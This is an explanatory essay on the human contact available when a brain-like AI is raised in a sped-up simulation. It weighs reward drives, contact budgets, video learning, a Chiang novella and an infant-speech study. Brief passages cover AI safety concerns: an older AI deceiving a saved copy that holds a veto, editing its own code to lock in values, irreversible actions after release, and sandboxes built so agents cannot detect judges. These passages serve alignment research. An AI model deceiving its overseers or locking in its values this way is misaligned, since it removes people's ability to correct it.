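# Using scarce human contact when an AI is raised faster than real time

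## Brain-like AI and the idea of a fast upbringing

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could learn as broadly as a person and would learn and form motives by the same general principles as the human brain. It would probably start out knowing almost nothing, as an infant does, and its values would depend partly on what happened to it while it learned. A computer could run that childhood much faster than real time, but the people guiding it would still think and talk at their usual pace.

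Suppose developers start such an AI on a Monday, in a simulated world that runs about a thousand times faster than ours. By the next Monday it has lived about twenty years. During its childhood, an observer notices it cheating another simulated child at a game and says, "That wasn't fair, and I think you know why." The sentence takes her four seconds to say, but the AI lives through more than an hour in that time, and the game is long over. If she then goes home and sleeps for eight hours, she misses about eleven months of its childhood.

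Subjective time is the time that passes in the AI's own experience, and the speed-up is subjective time divided by clock time. (These terms leave open whether the AI feels anything.) Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained as a physicist, gives the figures of a week and twenty years as a plausible example, not a forecast.

### Where the values would come from

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. It has inborn learning rules but must learn its contents, so its outputs are close to random early in life and gradually become useful with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely built in. It contains reflexes and innate drives, and it sends the Learning Subsystem reward signals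 that mark some things as good and others as bad.

A squirrel's cortex and a human's cortex may run roughly similar learning algorithms. On this account, they learn such different things largely because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the human's rewards, among many other things, winning other people's regard. The Steering Subsystem does this without understanding abstract ideas. A mouse's brainstem can detect a dark shape growing overhead and trigger flight without any concept of a hawk. A human brainstem has no concept of debt either. Someone who longs to get out of debt learned what debt is through the Learning Subsystem, and cares about it because experience tied the idea to things that innate drives reward or punish.

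Programmers would write most of a brain-like AGI's Steering Subsystem themselves. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes a reward function "slot" in the source code that they could fill with anything, and warns that a bad choice would produce an AGI with no concern for human welfare. The system probably needs some drives, such as curiosity, to become intelligent, but it probably doesn't need social instincts. As evidence, Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths, who can pass any quiz on ethics but are unmoved by it. Developers could therefore build a very capable AGI without the drives that make people care about one another, and he expects them to do so unless they work out how those drives operate and deliberately include them.

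This is why a loving childhood would not be enough. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in human homes, with affection and firm rules, and the animals are still notoriously dangerous. Byrnes's formula for a well-meaning AGI requires both the right innate drives and the right life experience.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, published in July 2026, Byrnes names two drives as the most promising starting point. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about you, and in people it leads to pride, shame and the wish to live up to a self-image. Byrnes would have the AI watch a great deal of video but also talk with live humans who can judge it, so real people would contribute to the upbringing mainly through Approval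 Reward. In humans, these drives have always operated "in a human body, in a human culture, at human speed", and a simulated childhood could change all three, so he does not assume that the drives would work as they do in children.

At least one other researcher, who proposed in 2016 that evolution had equipped the brain with many specialised training signals, supports the two-part picture. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, that researcher's article in Asterisk, calls Byrnes's version a remarkable synthesis. This is a sympathetic colleague's opinion rather than a test of the theory, which nobody can yet test on the kind of machine it is meant to describe.

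Byrnes and Jacob Cannell also disagree about which of the two terms gives developers more control. Byrnes considers the reward function by far the most important place to intervene. In his 2022 essay *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell expects the basic objectives and designs of intelligent systems to converge, which would leave the information an AI grows up with as the main thing developers can choose. A childhood with little human influence would waste developers' best opportunity if Cannell is right, and would still be a loss, though a smaller one, if Byrnes is right, because even well-chosen drives need suitable experience to work on.

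### One lifetime becomes one training run

A genome specifies a brain's learning rules and drives, and the brain learns the rest over a lifetime. Byrnes applies this idea to AI, comparing the source code to the genome and one training run to one lifetime. The run begins with random weights, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned, and ends, if things go well, with the equivalent of a competent adult. The AI develops its values during the run, rather than having someone install them in a separate stage.

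Evolution would correspond to an outer loop around all this, in which a program simulates many whole lives with different settings and keeps the settings that work best. Byrnes expects developers to use such searches to tune a limited number of parameters and to design the rest by hand, because every trial requires simulating a whole lifetime.

He thinks it is very hard to predict how long a run would take in real time, but that weeks or months are plausible. Developers will probably need many runs before one succeeds, and they will have to find whatever human time the method requires for each attempt. Once they have an adult AI they like, they can copy it. A thousand copies could go to a thousand different jobs with only some further training for each, and all of them would start with the character produced by the same upbringing, including its faults.

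### Learning that does not stop

Continual learning is learning that goes on throughout a system's existence, with no separate phases for training and use. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that most current AI systems do not naturally learn this way, so a language model that discusses a topic with you today will usually remember nothing of the discussion tomorrow. The model can use the text in front of it, called its context window, but *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that what it picks up there disappears when the conversation ends.

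Byrnes sees the difference as one of kind. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, from March 2026, uses "continual learning" only for lasting changes to the weights that can build on one another without limit, as when a fifteen-year-old becomes a leading expert by thirty-five. No set of notes would substitute for those twenty years. Byrnes predicts that a language model trained on text containing no linear algebra could not extend the subject, even with a shelf of linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Some readers disagreed. One argued that a model might learn to write itself explanations that later steps could build on, and another pointed to new methods that turn a document almost instantly into a weight update. This disagreement is about what language models can become and doesn't extend to brain-like AGI, which would by definition learn continually because brains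 do.

An AI might learn that demand falls when prices rise, and also that many studies find no job losses from a minimum wage. These claims seem to conflict, so it thinks them over and reaches a subtler view. A brain-like AI would use the same algorithm to do this in the third year of its simulated childhood as in the third year of its working life. That algorithm could also change its beliefs about how to treat people, and the desires that go with them.

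So the AI would keep changing between human contacts. In the example above, the woman who went home to sleep returns to an AI that has had eleven more months to form thoughts, habits and perhaps friendships. It may have learned what she meant by her earlier correction, or it may have drawn a conclusion she never intended, such as that cheating is fine when no one is watching. Researchers use the term value drift for change in what an AI wants as it keeps learning, and at a high speed-up a lot of drift can happen during a short absence.

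The problem continues after childhood. Byrnes compares it to that of a new president who sincerely wants to resist corruption for a whole term. The president can give the bank passwords to an honest accountant and keep meeting a level-headed friend, but can't reliably control what he or she will want later. Developers could save a copy of the young AI and let it veto the older one's decisions. But the older AI might learn to deceive the copy, or might have changed for the better, in which case the veto would do harm.

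As a first approximation, Byrnes expects that after long enough in the real world, an AGI's conduct will depend on its innate drives and on that world, and its childhood will hardly matter. Similarly, children who behave as their parents wish at home often settle into quite different habits after some years in a distant city. But Byrnes heavily qualifies his claim. People from very different cultures keep different ideas of a good life. An AGI might also take irreversible actions soon after it leaves the simulation, or edit its own code to make the desires it grew up with permanent. Its childhood would then matter a great deal, because it would act on those desires before later experience could change them.

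It is unclear whether developers should want to prevent all drift. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a dilemma. If developers leave the AI's values open, they cannot predict what it will want once technology and its own understanding have changed. If they fix certain values early, they rule out moral growth and may end up with something brittle. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable and has no answer.

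Current methods offer limited help. The keynote lecture *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) observes that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that stays the same. An examiner can test such a model once and expect the result to hold, but a continual learner may change after the test.

### Why raise it in a simulation

Speed is one reason to raise an AI in simulation. A robot learning to pour milk in a real kitchen has to wait for the milk to flow, however fast its processor is, but a simulated kitchen can be sped up to match the processor.

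Cannell gives other reasons for using simulation, safety first among them. Engineers now test nuclear weapons and cars in simulation, and he considers an untested AGI more dangerous than either. A simulation also lets developers repeat an upbringing with changes, branch off the promising versions, drop the rest, and control what the AI can find out. Cannell would raise his agents in worlds without advanced technology, where they would have no concept of a computer and so could hardly suspect that they were inside one. He remarks that a born genius in a village of 400 BCE might at best become a Plato and would more likely become a farmer. He suggests that the first worlds could be as simple as a text adventure run by a language model. Later ones might resemble the building game Minecraft and eventually become nearly photorealistic.

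In Cannell's simulations, unlike the upbringing in the opening example, information generally flows only outward. Human judges score how the agents treat one another, but the agents never learn of the scores, so they cannot behave well merely to please the judges. This makes the simulations a good test, but it also means the judges teach the agents nothing. Developers who want people to shape an AI's values as it grows must let information into the simulation, which weakens the protection against agents behaving well just to please people. Cannell acknowledges that careful human participation may be necessary to start the first populations.

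He also doubts that large AIs will run at great serial speed, and expects developers to run many in parallel instead. That would bring each AI's pace closer to that of the people raising it, but a small staff would then have to raise hundreds of AIs at once.

### Why human feedback does not speed up

A faster computer shortens every part of an exchange except the human part, because a person still has to take in what the AI did, decide what to make of it and reply. Developers can play the AI a recording of a person at a thousand times normal speed, but the recorded person will not respond to what the AI does.

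Byrnes considers the most literal form of human guidance, in which people supply the rewards in place of the Steering Subsystem. Even at ordinary human speed, an AI might have about ten thoughts a second, each needing a reward. People could not keep up, and they would not understand what they were grading, because the thoughts would be patterns of activity in a network full of concepts the AI had invented. He likens the task to judging a chess champion's play from raw data on the connections in the champion's brain. If people graded actions instead of thoughts, they could understand what they were grading and would have fewer judgements to make, but still far too many if the AI ran much faster than real time.

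Developers could slow the AI to human speed whenever someone wants to talk to it, but this takes clock time, which limits how often they can do it. They would therefore need to use a small amount of human contact efficiently, and there are three main ways to do so. In a check-in, they pause the upbringing at a planned moment or after a warning sign so that people can interact with the AI and correct it. In batched review, people judge recordings of the AI's behaviour later, at their own pace. In amplification, models trained on human judgements or human behaviour can respond to the AI at computer speed when no person is available.

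## Working out how much live contact is available

The amount of live contact in a sped-up childhood depends on how fast the AI runs and how much extra training time its developers will accept. Nobody has built such an AI, so nobody knows how fast it will run. Published guesses range from ten times human speed to a thousand times or more.

### How fast the upbringing might run

Byrnes estimates a thousandfold speed-up by comparing chips with neurons. A chip can switch every half a nanosecond, while he roughly guesses that most neurons' timing is accurate only to about five milliseconds, which makes the chip about ten million times faster. Brains compensate by doing a vast number of things at once, and programmers may be much worse at dividing up the work. Byrnes argues that even if they are 10,000 times worse, a thousandfold speed-up would remain. He adds that the real figure could be much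 lower, or even higher.

Elsewhere he expects brain-like AIs to run at 10 to 100 times human speed. At those speeds, twenty years of experience would take between ten weeks and two years. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that training from random weights to adult ability will take a couple of weeks, partly because programmers will find ways to run much of it in parallel.

The ratio of chip speed to neuron speed is a weak guide on its own to how fast an AI thinks. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a chip with a separate multiplying circuit for each of a language model's 175 billion connections might run the model one to two million times faster than a brain. But the H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, has only about 564,000 of these circuits, so the dedicated chip would need roughly 310,000 times as much silicon. Real processors use far fewer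 circuits by reusing each one many times, and they have to keep fetching the model's numbers from memory.

Cannell doubts that any single mind will run very fast because of this fetching. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, he notes that a graphics processor (GPU) of 2022 could do about a thousand simple operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. To be fully used, it has to use each number many times after fetching it, which it can do by running the same network on many inputs at once, as when a hundred copies of an AI live through a hundred different days. Running a single mind that has to finish one thought before it starts the next wastes most of the processor's power.

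Cannell estimates that a cluster of 1,000 GPUs could run 100 to 1,000 agents at human speed or faster if they share most of their skills, concepts and memories. He expects to compress twenty years of experience about a hundredfold, into some ten weeks, by pooling what parallel copies learn, so no single copy would need to think a hundred times faster than a person. Language models already gain speed from parallel processing. Cannell calculates that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, took in as many words in a few months as a person would in about 5,000 years. This is indirect evidence, since GPT-3 is much smaller and simpler than a brain.

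Byrnes considers memory a smaller obstacle, because he thinks people store much less information than their number of synapses suggests. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimated that an adult brain holds about 10 gigabytes. A high-end gaming GPU could read all of that a hundred times a second, and a person probably uses only a small part of it in any one thought. Most memories seem to stay inactive until something prompts them. For example, you may not notice how much a painting resembles a drawing from school until a friend mentions the drawing.

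Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one such GPU could run a human-level AI at human speed. He had lowered his odds a little after Cannell objected that packing memories so tightly would require extra computation. A reader later reminded him of savants who have memorised thousands of books, and he raised his ceiling to 100 gigabytes but kept his forecast.

Even if Byrnes is right that one GPU is enough for human speed, a thousandfold speed-up would be much harder. Suppose an AI has ten thoughts a second at human speed and reads its whole 10-gigabyte memory for each one. Running it a thousand times faster would take the combined memory bandwidth of about a hundred of those GPUs, and they would have to exchange results quickly enough to work as one mind. That may be possible, but it is far from assured, so it makes sense to work out the available contact for a range of speeds.

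### Keeping the AI running or slowing it down

Suppose the speed-up is 1,000 and the AI keeps running while someone talks to it. A three-second sentence lasts 50 subjective minutes, and the AI hears about one word every six minutes. Developers could record the sentence and play it back at the AI's own speed, but the AI would still have waited 50 minutes to hear it. In a conversation with ten human replies of five seconds each, it would wait about fourteen hours in total, which is more like exchanging letters than talking. The conversation doesn't delay training, though, because the childhood continues during the waits. At a speed-up of 10, the same three-second sentence would last only half a minute.

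Alternatively, developers can slow the AI to human speed during a conversation. The AI and the human can then answer each other normally, but the AI gains one hour of experience per hour of conversation instead of a thousand. Each hour of contact therefore adds almost exactly an hour to the training run.

If developers slow the AI down for contact, they may as well slow it all the way to human speed, because an intermediate speed saves very little time. If the AI runs at speed *s* during contact and at speed *S* the rest of the time, each hour of contact adds 1 − *s*/*S* hours to the run. With *S* at 1,000 times human speed, talking to the AI at ten times human speed still adds 0.99 hours. To halve the added time, developers would have to keep the AI at 500 times human speed, and a three-second sentence would last 25 minutes for the AI.

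### The contact budget

A year contains about 31.6 million seconds, so an AI with speed-up *S* lives through a year in 31.6 million / *S* seconds of clock time. If developers will let the run grow by a fraction *f*, they can spend the extra time on slowed contact:

slowed contact per subjective year = 31.6 million seconds × *f* / *S*

The table gives illustrative results for an AI that really does think *S* times faster than a person.

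| Speed-up (*S*) | Clock time for twenty years without slowed contact | Contact per subjective year if the run grows by 1% | If it grows by 10% | If it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 years | 8.8 hours | 88 hours | 877 hours |
| 100 | 73 days | 53 minutes | 8.8 hours | 88 hours |
| 1,000 | 7.3 days | 5.3 minutes | 53 minutes | 8.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 17.5 hours | 32 seconds | 5.3 minutes | 53 minutes |
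| 100,000 | 1.8 hours | 3 seconds | 32 seconds | 5.3 minutes |

The formula slightly understates the budget at low speed-ups, because the AI keeps gaining experience while it talks. The error is about 11% at a speed-up of 10 and 1% at 100.

With a speed-up of a thousand and a run that is 10% longer, the AI gets 53 minutes of slowed contact a year, or about seventeen and a half hours in its whole childhood. That is very little, but contact shrinks to seconds a year only if the speed-up is very high or developers accept almost no delay. At a speed-up of a thousand, it falls below a minute a year only if they add less than twenty minutes to the week-long run.

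Developers can also start from the amount of contact they want. Byrnes considers a training method that demands thousands of hours of back-and-forth with a person. For example, 5,000 hours spread over twenty years is about 41 minutes a day. At a speed-up of a thousand, the run would take 175 hours without this contact and 5,175 hours with it. The contact would make the run about 30 times as long, seven months instead of a week.

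At a speed-up of 100, the same contact would make the run about four times as long, and at 10 it would make the run about 26% longer. The added delay is between six and seven months in every case, but it is a larger proportion of the run at higher speeds because the rest of the childhood takes less time.

### Sharing the contact among copies

Developers could shorten the delay by talking to many copies of the AI at once. Byrnes suggests that ten copies could each talk to a different person for an hour, and developers would then merge the changes to the copies' weights. With 100 copies, 5,000 hours of contact becomes 50 hours for each. The week-long run then grows by about 29%, to a little over nine days.

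People still have to work all 5,000 hours, so developers have replaced a shortage of clock time with a labour cost. They now need a hundred people who can each talk to an AI for more than five hours a day for nine days. If it takes twenty runs to produce an AI the developers are happy with, the conversations will take 100,000 hours of work. But twenty runs in a row would take about six months, compared with nearly twelve years using a single copy.

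If Cannell is right and the speed-up comes entirely from parallel copies, developers could provide human contact without slowing the copies or lengthening the run. Suppose a hundred copies live at human speed for 73 days and pool their experience, which totals twenty years. The table does not apply here, because no copy thinks faster than a person, and a three-second sentence lasts three seconds for the copy that hears it. Developers could provide 5,000 hours of contact by keeping about three people on duty around the clock. Labour would be the only limit, but it could be a severe one, since keeping every copy company all the time would take a hundred people on duty and about 175,000 hours of work.

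Both plans depend on merging, which nobody has tried with a brain-like AI. Cannell notes that in today's batch training, parallel instances of a network share only their long-term memory. Each has its own short-term memory, so a copy would not know about another copy's conversation until developers merged the two. He also imagines a process like sleep, in which an AI would train on experiences recorded from its other copies. He would keep the copies in separate simulated worlds, because putting a hundred identical minds in one village would make it less realistic. Too much sharing could also produce what he calls a hivemind, with little variety among the AIs.

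Byrnes expects merged conversations to teach almost as much as consecutive ones, especially if they cover different topics. They would teach much less if each lesson depended on the last. For example, when the observer tells the AI that cheating at the game was unfair, the AI might answer that the other child cheated first, and the useful next lesson would be about revenge. If a hundred people give a hundred copies the first lesson at the same moment, none of them can use the answers the others receive, and they may all spend their hour on that same lesson.

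More frequent merging would help. If developers merge the copies after every hour of conversation, 50 hours of contact allows 50 rounds, and each round can build on all the earlier ones, but that is still 50 lessons in sequence instead of 5,000. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 hours have to come one after another. Those hours add 500 hours to the run, and the other 4,500, spread over 100 copies, add 45. The run is then about four times as long as it would be with no slowed contact, and even an unlimited number of copies would barely shorten it.

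### More judgements or faster judgements

Throughput is the number of judgements that people can make on a given budget. Latency is the delay before each judgement arrives. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* draws this distinction for AI systems in general and argues that the cost of human time is often the real constraint. With enough time, a person could usually work out whether an AI's action was good, but the AI takes so many actions that developers can pay people to study each one only briefly.

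Suppose an AI makes twenty choices a day that deserve a person's judgement. Over twenty years it makes about 146,000 of them, so 5,000 hours of human work allows two minutes for each. Developers might do better to study one choice in ten for twenty minutes. This would make sense if very capable AIs learn more from each judgement than current ones do, which the essay treats as an important open question. A reader replied with a paper in which larger models learned more efficiently from experience. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, since those models were not brain-like AIs.

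Hiring more people increases the number of judgements they can make in an hour, but doesn't make each judgement faster. If a judgement takes an hour and the AI runs a thousand times faster than real time, the judgement arrives about six weeks late in the AI's time, however many reviewers there are. If the AI cheated a child, by then the child may have forgiven it or stopped playing with it, and the AI may have cheated many more times.

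*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* gives two general reasons why delay is harmful. AI agents may have to sit idle while people review a risky action, and training that updates a model as it acts works less well when feedback comes late. Developers can avoid the second problem by pausing the AI until the judgement is ready. If the judgement takes an hour, the run takes an hour longer, but the AI receives the judgement immediately in subjective time.

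### The competitive cost of slowing down

Byrnes's main practical worry about long periods of slowed contact is competition. If the technology allows a thousandfold speed-up, a team that insists on thousands of hours of conversation will be at a strong disadvantage against teams that have convinced themselves, rightly or wrongly, that they can do without it. He concludes that developers should look for any way to reduce live contact that still produces an AI with good motives. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he asks why anyone would run a year-long training when they could spend a few months making the algorithm faster and finish the same training much sooner.

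Byrnes's broader forecast makes this pressure severe. He guesses that superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better and faster than people at working things out in almost every field, will arrive zero to two years after the first brain-like systems that look important. He also expects training to need so little computing power that tens of thousands of groups could do it. A deliberate slowdown would then require a group that was far ahead, kept its algorithms secret and was willing to use up its lead. He thinks this would gain months at best.

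Byrnes acknowledges that most AI safety researchers reject this forecast and expect today's language models to develop into superintelligence more gradually. If early brain-like AI needs the 100 to 1,000 high-end GPUs that Cannell estimates, fewer groups could compete, though many companies could still afford them. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how close the nearest rival is and how much longer the upbringing takes.

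Developers also wouldn't need the full amount of live contact in every run. They could find basic faults in fast runs with no live contact and save their conversations for promising designs. They would learn less from these fast runs about drives such as Approval Reward, which are supposed to respond to real people. In the later runs, they could slow the AI only at chosen stages. With 500 hours of slowed contact instead of 5,000, a run at a thousandfold speed-up would take four weeks, even without parallel copies.

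Developers could also accept the delay. Seven months is short compared with the twenty years of a human upbringing, and they need only one successful run because they can copy the result. A team with a year's lead could wait that long, but a team one month ahead of a careless rival would need the rival to agree to slow down too.

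## Deciding what live contact is needed for

If an AI is raised a thousand times faster than real time and its developers let the training run grow by 10% to make room for conversation, they can talk to it for about seventeen and a half hours over its whole childhood. Whether that is enough depends on what the conversations are for. Contact with a real person could trigger the AI's innate social drives, teach it what people want, give it practice with partners who react to what it does, or correct its mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much each of these matters and which of them require a live person.

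### What the hours could buy

Programmers might give the AI something like Approval Reward, a drive that makes it pleasant to be well thought of. This drive might stay inactive until someone responds to the AI in person, and a few encounters might be enough to activate it. A developer who believes this should arrange a small number of very good meetings, probably early in the AI's childhood, with people who look at the AI, use its name and react to it immediately.

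Information about what people want is much easier to get without a live person, because books, films and letters are full of it and the AI can take them in at its own speed. Conversation is worth the time only for what these records don't cover, such as what a particular group of people would choose in a situation nobody has written about. In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to building an AI that finds its limits by misbehaving, as a toddler does, and suggests that it should just ask. At two minutes per answer, seventeen and a half hours is enough for 525 answers. A developer using live contact for this purpose should let the AI save up its questions and put them to many different people.

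Practice takes far more live contact. Someone who has read a great deal about quarrels may still be bad at making up after one, because each person's next remark depends on what the other just said. The budget of 53 minutes a year provides less contact than many children get in a morning. Developers who think practice is essential therefore need something like the 5,000-hour budget, which adds about seven months to the run, unless other AIs or simulated people can serve as partners.

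Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) gives an example of a mistake that needs correcting. It is about digients, digital creatures that people buy as pets and raise in a virtual world. One owner sees her digient hug another that has fallen over, and praises it lavishly. The digient then pushes a different one over, hugs it and looks to her for praise. A recording of a kind parent would continue unchanged, so somebody has to notice what the digient has actually learned and respond to that. If a correction takes ten minutes, the budget covers 105 of them, or about five per subjective year, so developers would need a good way to find the few mistakes that most deserve a person's time.

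A single conversation can serve several of these purposes. When the observer tells the AI that its cheating was unfair, she corrects it, shows it something about what people value, and perhaps makes it feel something like shame. But developers still have to decide which purposes they need her for, because a recording can replace her for only some of them.

### The case for a human family

David Jilk and co-authors argued in 2017 for raising such an AI among people. They were writing about AI that imitates the essential computations of human thought, and they held that it makes sense to reason about this kind of AI, unlike others, by analogy with human beings. They suggested that drives which promote social interaction may be essential to the growth of intelligence as well as to friendliness. Byrnes expects that intelligence can do without such drives, and cites sociopaths as evidence. If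 Jilk and his co-authors are right, developers who leave out the social drives will end up with a less capable AI, which gives them a selfish reason to include them.

Under the proposal, developers first work out how human social instincts operate and build them into the AI, and then a loving family raises it. In a later essay, *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, Jilk argues that nobody could capture human interests in a formula for rewards. He would have the AI "educated and reared much like a human child", so that it learns those interests through experience.

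Much of this plan's appeal is that developers would not need to know which part of a childhood makes an adult kind. Every kind adult so far has grown up among people who responded to them. A family triggers a child's drives, teaches the child facts, gives them practice and corrects them, all in the same afternoon. Developers who cut live contact to save time are betting that it isn't needed, and they may learn they were wrong only after making a thousand copies of the adult AI.

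Despite his remarks about wolves and chimpanzees, Byrnes thinks a loving family would probably work as the experience half of his formula. He questions whether it is necessary, practical or the best option, and he and Jilk agree that the drives have to come first.

*Detached Lever Fallacy* argues that a child who grows kinder when its parents are kind does so because of an inborn tendency, which evolution built gene by gene. An AI has no such tendency unless programmers write one, and Yudkowsky thinks unconditional niceness would be easier to write than niceness that depends on good parents. On this argument, live contact has no benefit until programmers have written such drives, which they haven't yet. Byrnes, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, reports good progress on working out the human drives but says much remains to be done. He has suggested that researchers might realistically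 hope to understand only the fifth of the social-instinct circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that produces 80% of people's social intuitions and behaviour.

One of Jilk's co-authors no longer thinks this way of thinking is enough to make such an AI safe. The co-author doubts that developers will manage to copy the instincts, or that the instincts would suffice, because people who have them behave well mainly within the society they are used to. Ordinary people have gone along with slavery and genocide, sometimes because they feared for their families if they stood apart from their neighbours. Developers would learn little from a gentle upbringing about how an AI would act under that kind of pressure. If they take this objection seriously, they might spend some of their contact hours on people who try to talk the AI into doing wrong.

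### Watching people instead of talking to them

Byrnes suspects that the AI could learn most of what it needs by watching people. He says he tends to stress watching over interaction more than most people do. He doesn't think developers could leave interaction out entirely, but he thinks it might be only a finishing touch.

Watching, in his sense, takes effort. An observer can choose what to attend to, guess what a person will do next and check the guess, and later try the same thing alone. A child who watches her aunt calm a crying baby may practise on a doll that evening. An AI could do all this with ordinary online video.

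Byrnes's main evidence comes from David Lancy's *Anthropology of Childhood*, which concludes that most cultures rarely pass on what they know through direct teaching. Lancy found that when adults do teach, they are usually trying to manage the child's behaviour, not to pass on the skills the community depends on. Byrnes infers that educated Westerners overrate explicit instruction and feedback because their own culture uses so much of it.

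This is good evidence that children can learn a great deal without lessons, but weaker evidence that they can learn without interaction. A girl who learns to cook by watching her mother also fetches water for her, gets in her way, makes her laugh and is scolded when she burns the food. Nobody is teaching her, but people respond to her all day. Lancy's finding also leaves room for correction, since the teaching that adults do in these societies is aimed at managing children's behaviour. Byrnes replies that this management seems to have little to do with how the adults want the child to behave when grown up. That may be true, but it is a guess about long-term effects, and the rarity of teaching doesn't settle it.

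Video has large practical advantages over live contact. An AI that watched for five subjective hours a day would get through 36,500 hours of video in twenty subjective years without lengthening the run. People could also label the videos beforehand, at their own pace. Byrnes suggests, while admitting that it sounds stupid, that developers could reward the AI for paying attention to a happy character, so that it comes to want people to be happy. Developers who need twenty runs could label the videos once and reuse the labels, whereas they would have to hold live conversations again in every run.

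Another kind of label would mark which characters deserve admiration. Byrnes thinks people tend to imitate those they admire and adopt their values, and may deliberately act unlike those they look down on. A parent can only hope that a teenage son will admire his father more than a delinquent classmate, but an AI's developers might be able to choose its heroes by directly adjusting how good or bad each person seems to it.

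Video, though, can't provide the Approval Reward that Byrnes's theory needs. Sympathy Reward could work on film, because a viewer can be glad that a character is happy, but Approval Reward depends on what someone thinks of *you*, and a film character has no thoughts about the viewer. An AI raised on video might learn how pride and shame look in other people without anyone ever having been proud of the AI itself. This fits with Byrnes's more recent proposal, which keeps some live conversation alongside the video.

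### Digital minds left to themselves

Chiang takes the opposite view in *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, which describes in some detail what might happen to digital beings that run fast without people. Its outcomes are fictional, so they are evidence only of what one careful writer finds plausible. But the story separates parts of an upbringing that arguments about speed tend to lump together.

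In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, the company Blue Gamma raises digital creatures called digients, speeding up everything that doesn't need people and using its trainers' time for the rest. The digients start out knowing almost nothing and need a few subjective months to learn to see, move their limbs and understand how solid objects behave. Blue Gamma runs this stage in about a week, then switches to real time when they are ready for language and company. Trainers in America, Australia and England take turns so that lessons can continue around the clock, and the digients' equivalent of sleep also runs fast.

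Some years later, a group of researchers tests whether digients could found a civilisation on their own. They copy digients that can already read, put them on private islands with libraries of books and software, and run the islands at high speed. Every population goes feral, though none becomes violent. At first the digients keep going to lessons and playgrounds out of habit, but nobody reinforces the routine and they stop. They drift into loose troops, treat every object as a toy and gradually lose their skills. The researchers try again with more varied digients, automated incentives and hardships that punish idleness. A few of the new populations avoid going feral, but none makes progress towards advanced technology.

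The characters disagree about the cause, much as Byrnes and Jilk do. The researchers decide that the digients' genome lacks something. Derek, who designs the digients' bodies and is raising two of them, thinks a mind needs other minds to cultivate it and that a library can't replace them.

A rival company then creates digients that can do without people. It breeds them to be asocial and obsessive, and discards the vast majority as psychologically malformed. The few successes study happily for subjective weeks with only tutoring software, and they beat the sociable digients at mathematics. But when a friendly stranger greets one of them, it can talk only about wanting to solve puzzles. Another is a superb personal assistant but will work only for the man who trained it. The man's employers spend years retraining it from earlier saved states to get a version that accepts new owners. Being raised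 alone at high speed gives these digients ability but not much character, which is close to what Byrnes fears from an AGI without social drives.

Near the end of the novella, Ana, a former zookeeper who has spent years raising a digient called Jax, concludes that experience is "algorithmically incompressible". She thinks the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to acquire. *The Everyday Life of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a critical study, likewise stresses how knowledge and friendship in the novella build up gradually through everyday life.

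Ana may be right that nobody can skip the experiences, but that doesn't mean they must take twenty years of real time. A sped-up AI would still live through all twenty years. Only the time it spends with people can't be sped up, and the story doesn't establish how much of the twenty years that has to be. Blue Gamma's digients come through their fast first months unharmed. Ana tells a possible investor that a big enough society of well-raised digients could one day run at high speed without going feral, though she privately has little confidence in this.

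### Live speakers against recordings

Experiments with babies offer a partial test of the video proposal. Young infants can tell apart the speech sounds of any language, but between six and twelve months they get much worse at this for languages they don't hear. In the best-known experiment, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (*Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, 2003) tested whether a little Mandarin could reverse this decline in American babies, and whether the Mandarin had to come from a live person.

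The researchers began with 32 nine-month-olds from homes where everyone spoke only English. Half the babies had twelve 25-minute sessions with Mandarin speakers over four weeks, and the other half had the same sessions in English. The adult read picture books and played with toys, made frequent eye contact and called the babies by name. Afterwards, the researchers played the babies a repeating Mandarin syllable that sometimes changed to a similar one, a contrast English doesn't use. A baby who turned its head at the change got to see a mechanical toy, such as a bear banging a drum.

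The babies who had heard Mandarin scored 65.7% on this test, and the English group scored 56.7%. Guessing would give 50%. After five hours of contact, the Mandarin group did as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives. The delay before the test, which ranged from two to twelve days, made no detectable difference.

In a second experiment, 32 more babies received the Mandarin sessions on DVD or as audio only. The same four speakers used the same books and toys, and the camera filmed them from where a baby would sit. These babies heard about 50,000 syllables on average, compared with about 33,000 for the babies with live speakers. Neither the DVD group nor the audio group did detectably better than the babies who had heard only English.

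Live contact had a large effect. The gap between the Mandarin and English groups was about 1.2 standard deviations, calculated from the standard errors that Kuhl and colleagues report. But only 21 babies finished the first experiment, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 16 percentage points. Six of the sixteen babies in the live Mandarin group dropped out, compared with one of the sixteen in the DVD group, so the babies who stayed in the live group may have been the ones who enjoyed the sessions most. The researchers also tested live and recorded speech in separate experiments, so they didn't assign babies at random between the two.

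The babies also paid less attention to the recordings. On a five-point scale, observers rated their attention at about 3.5 for live speakers, 2.8 for the DVD and 1.5 for sound alone. Boredom could explain part of the result, but probably not all of it, because the DVD held the babies' attention much better than sound alone but taught them no more.

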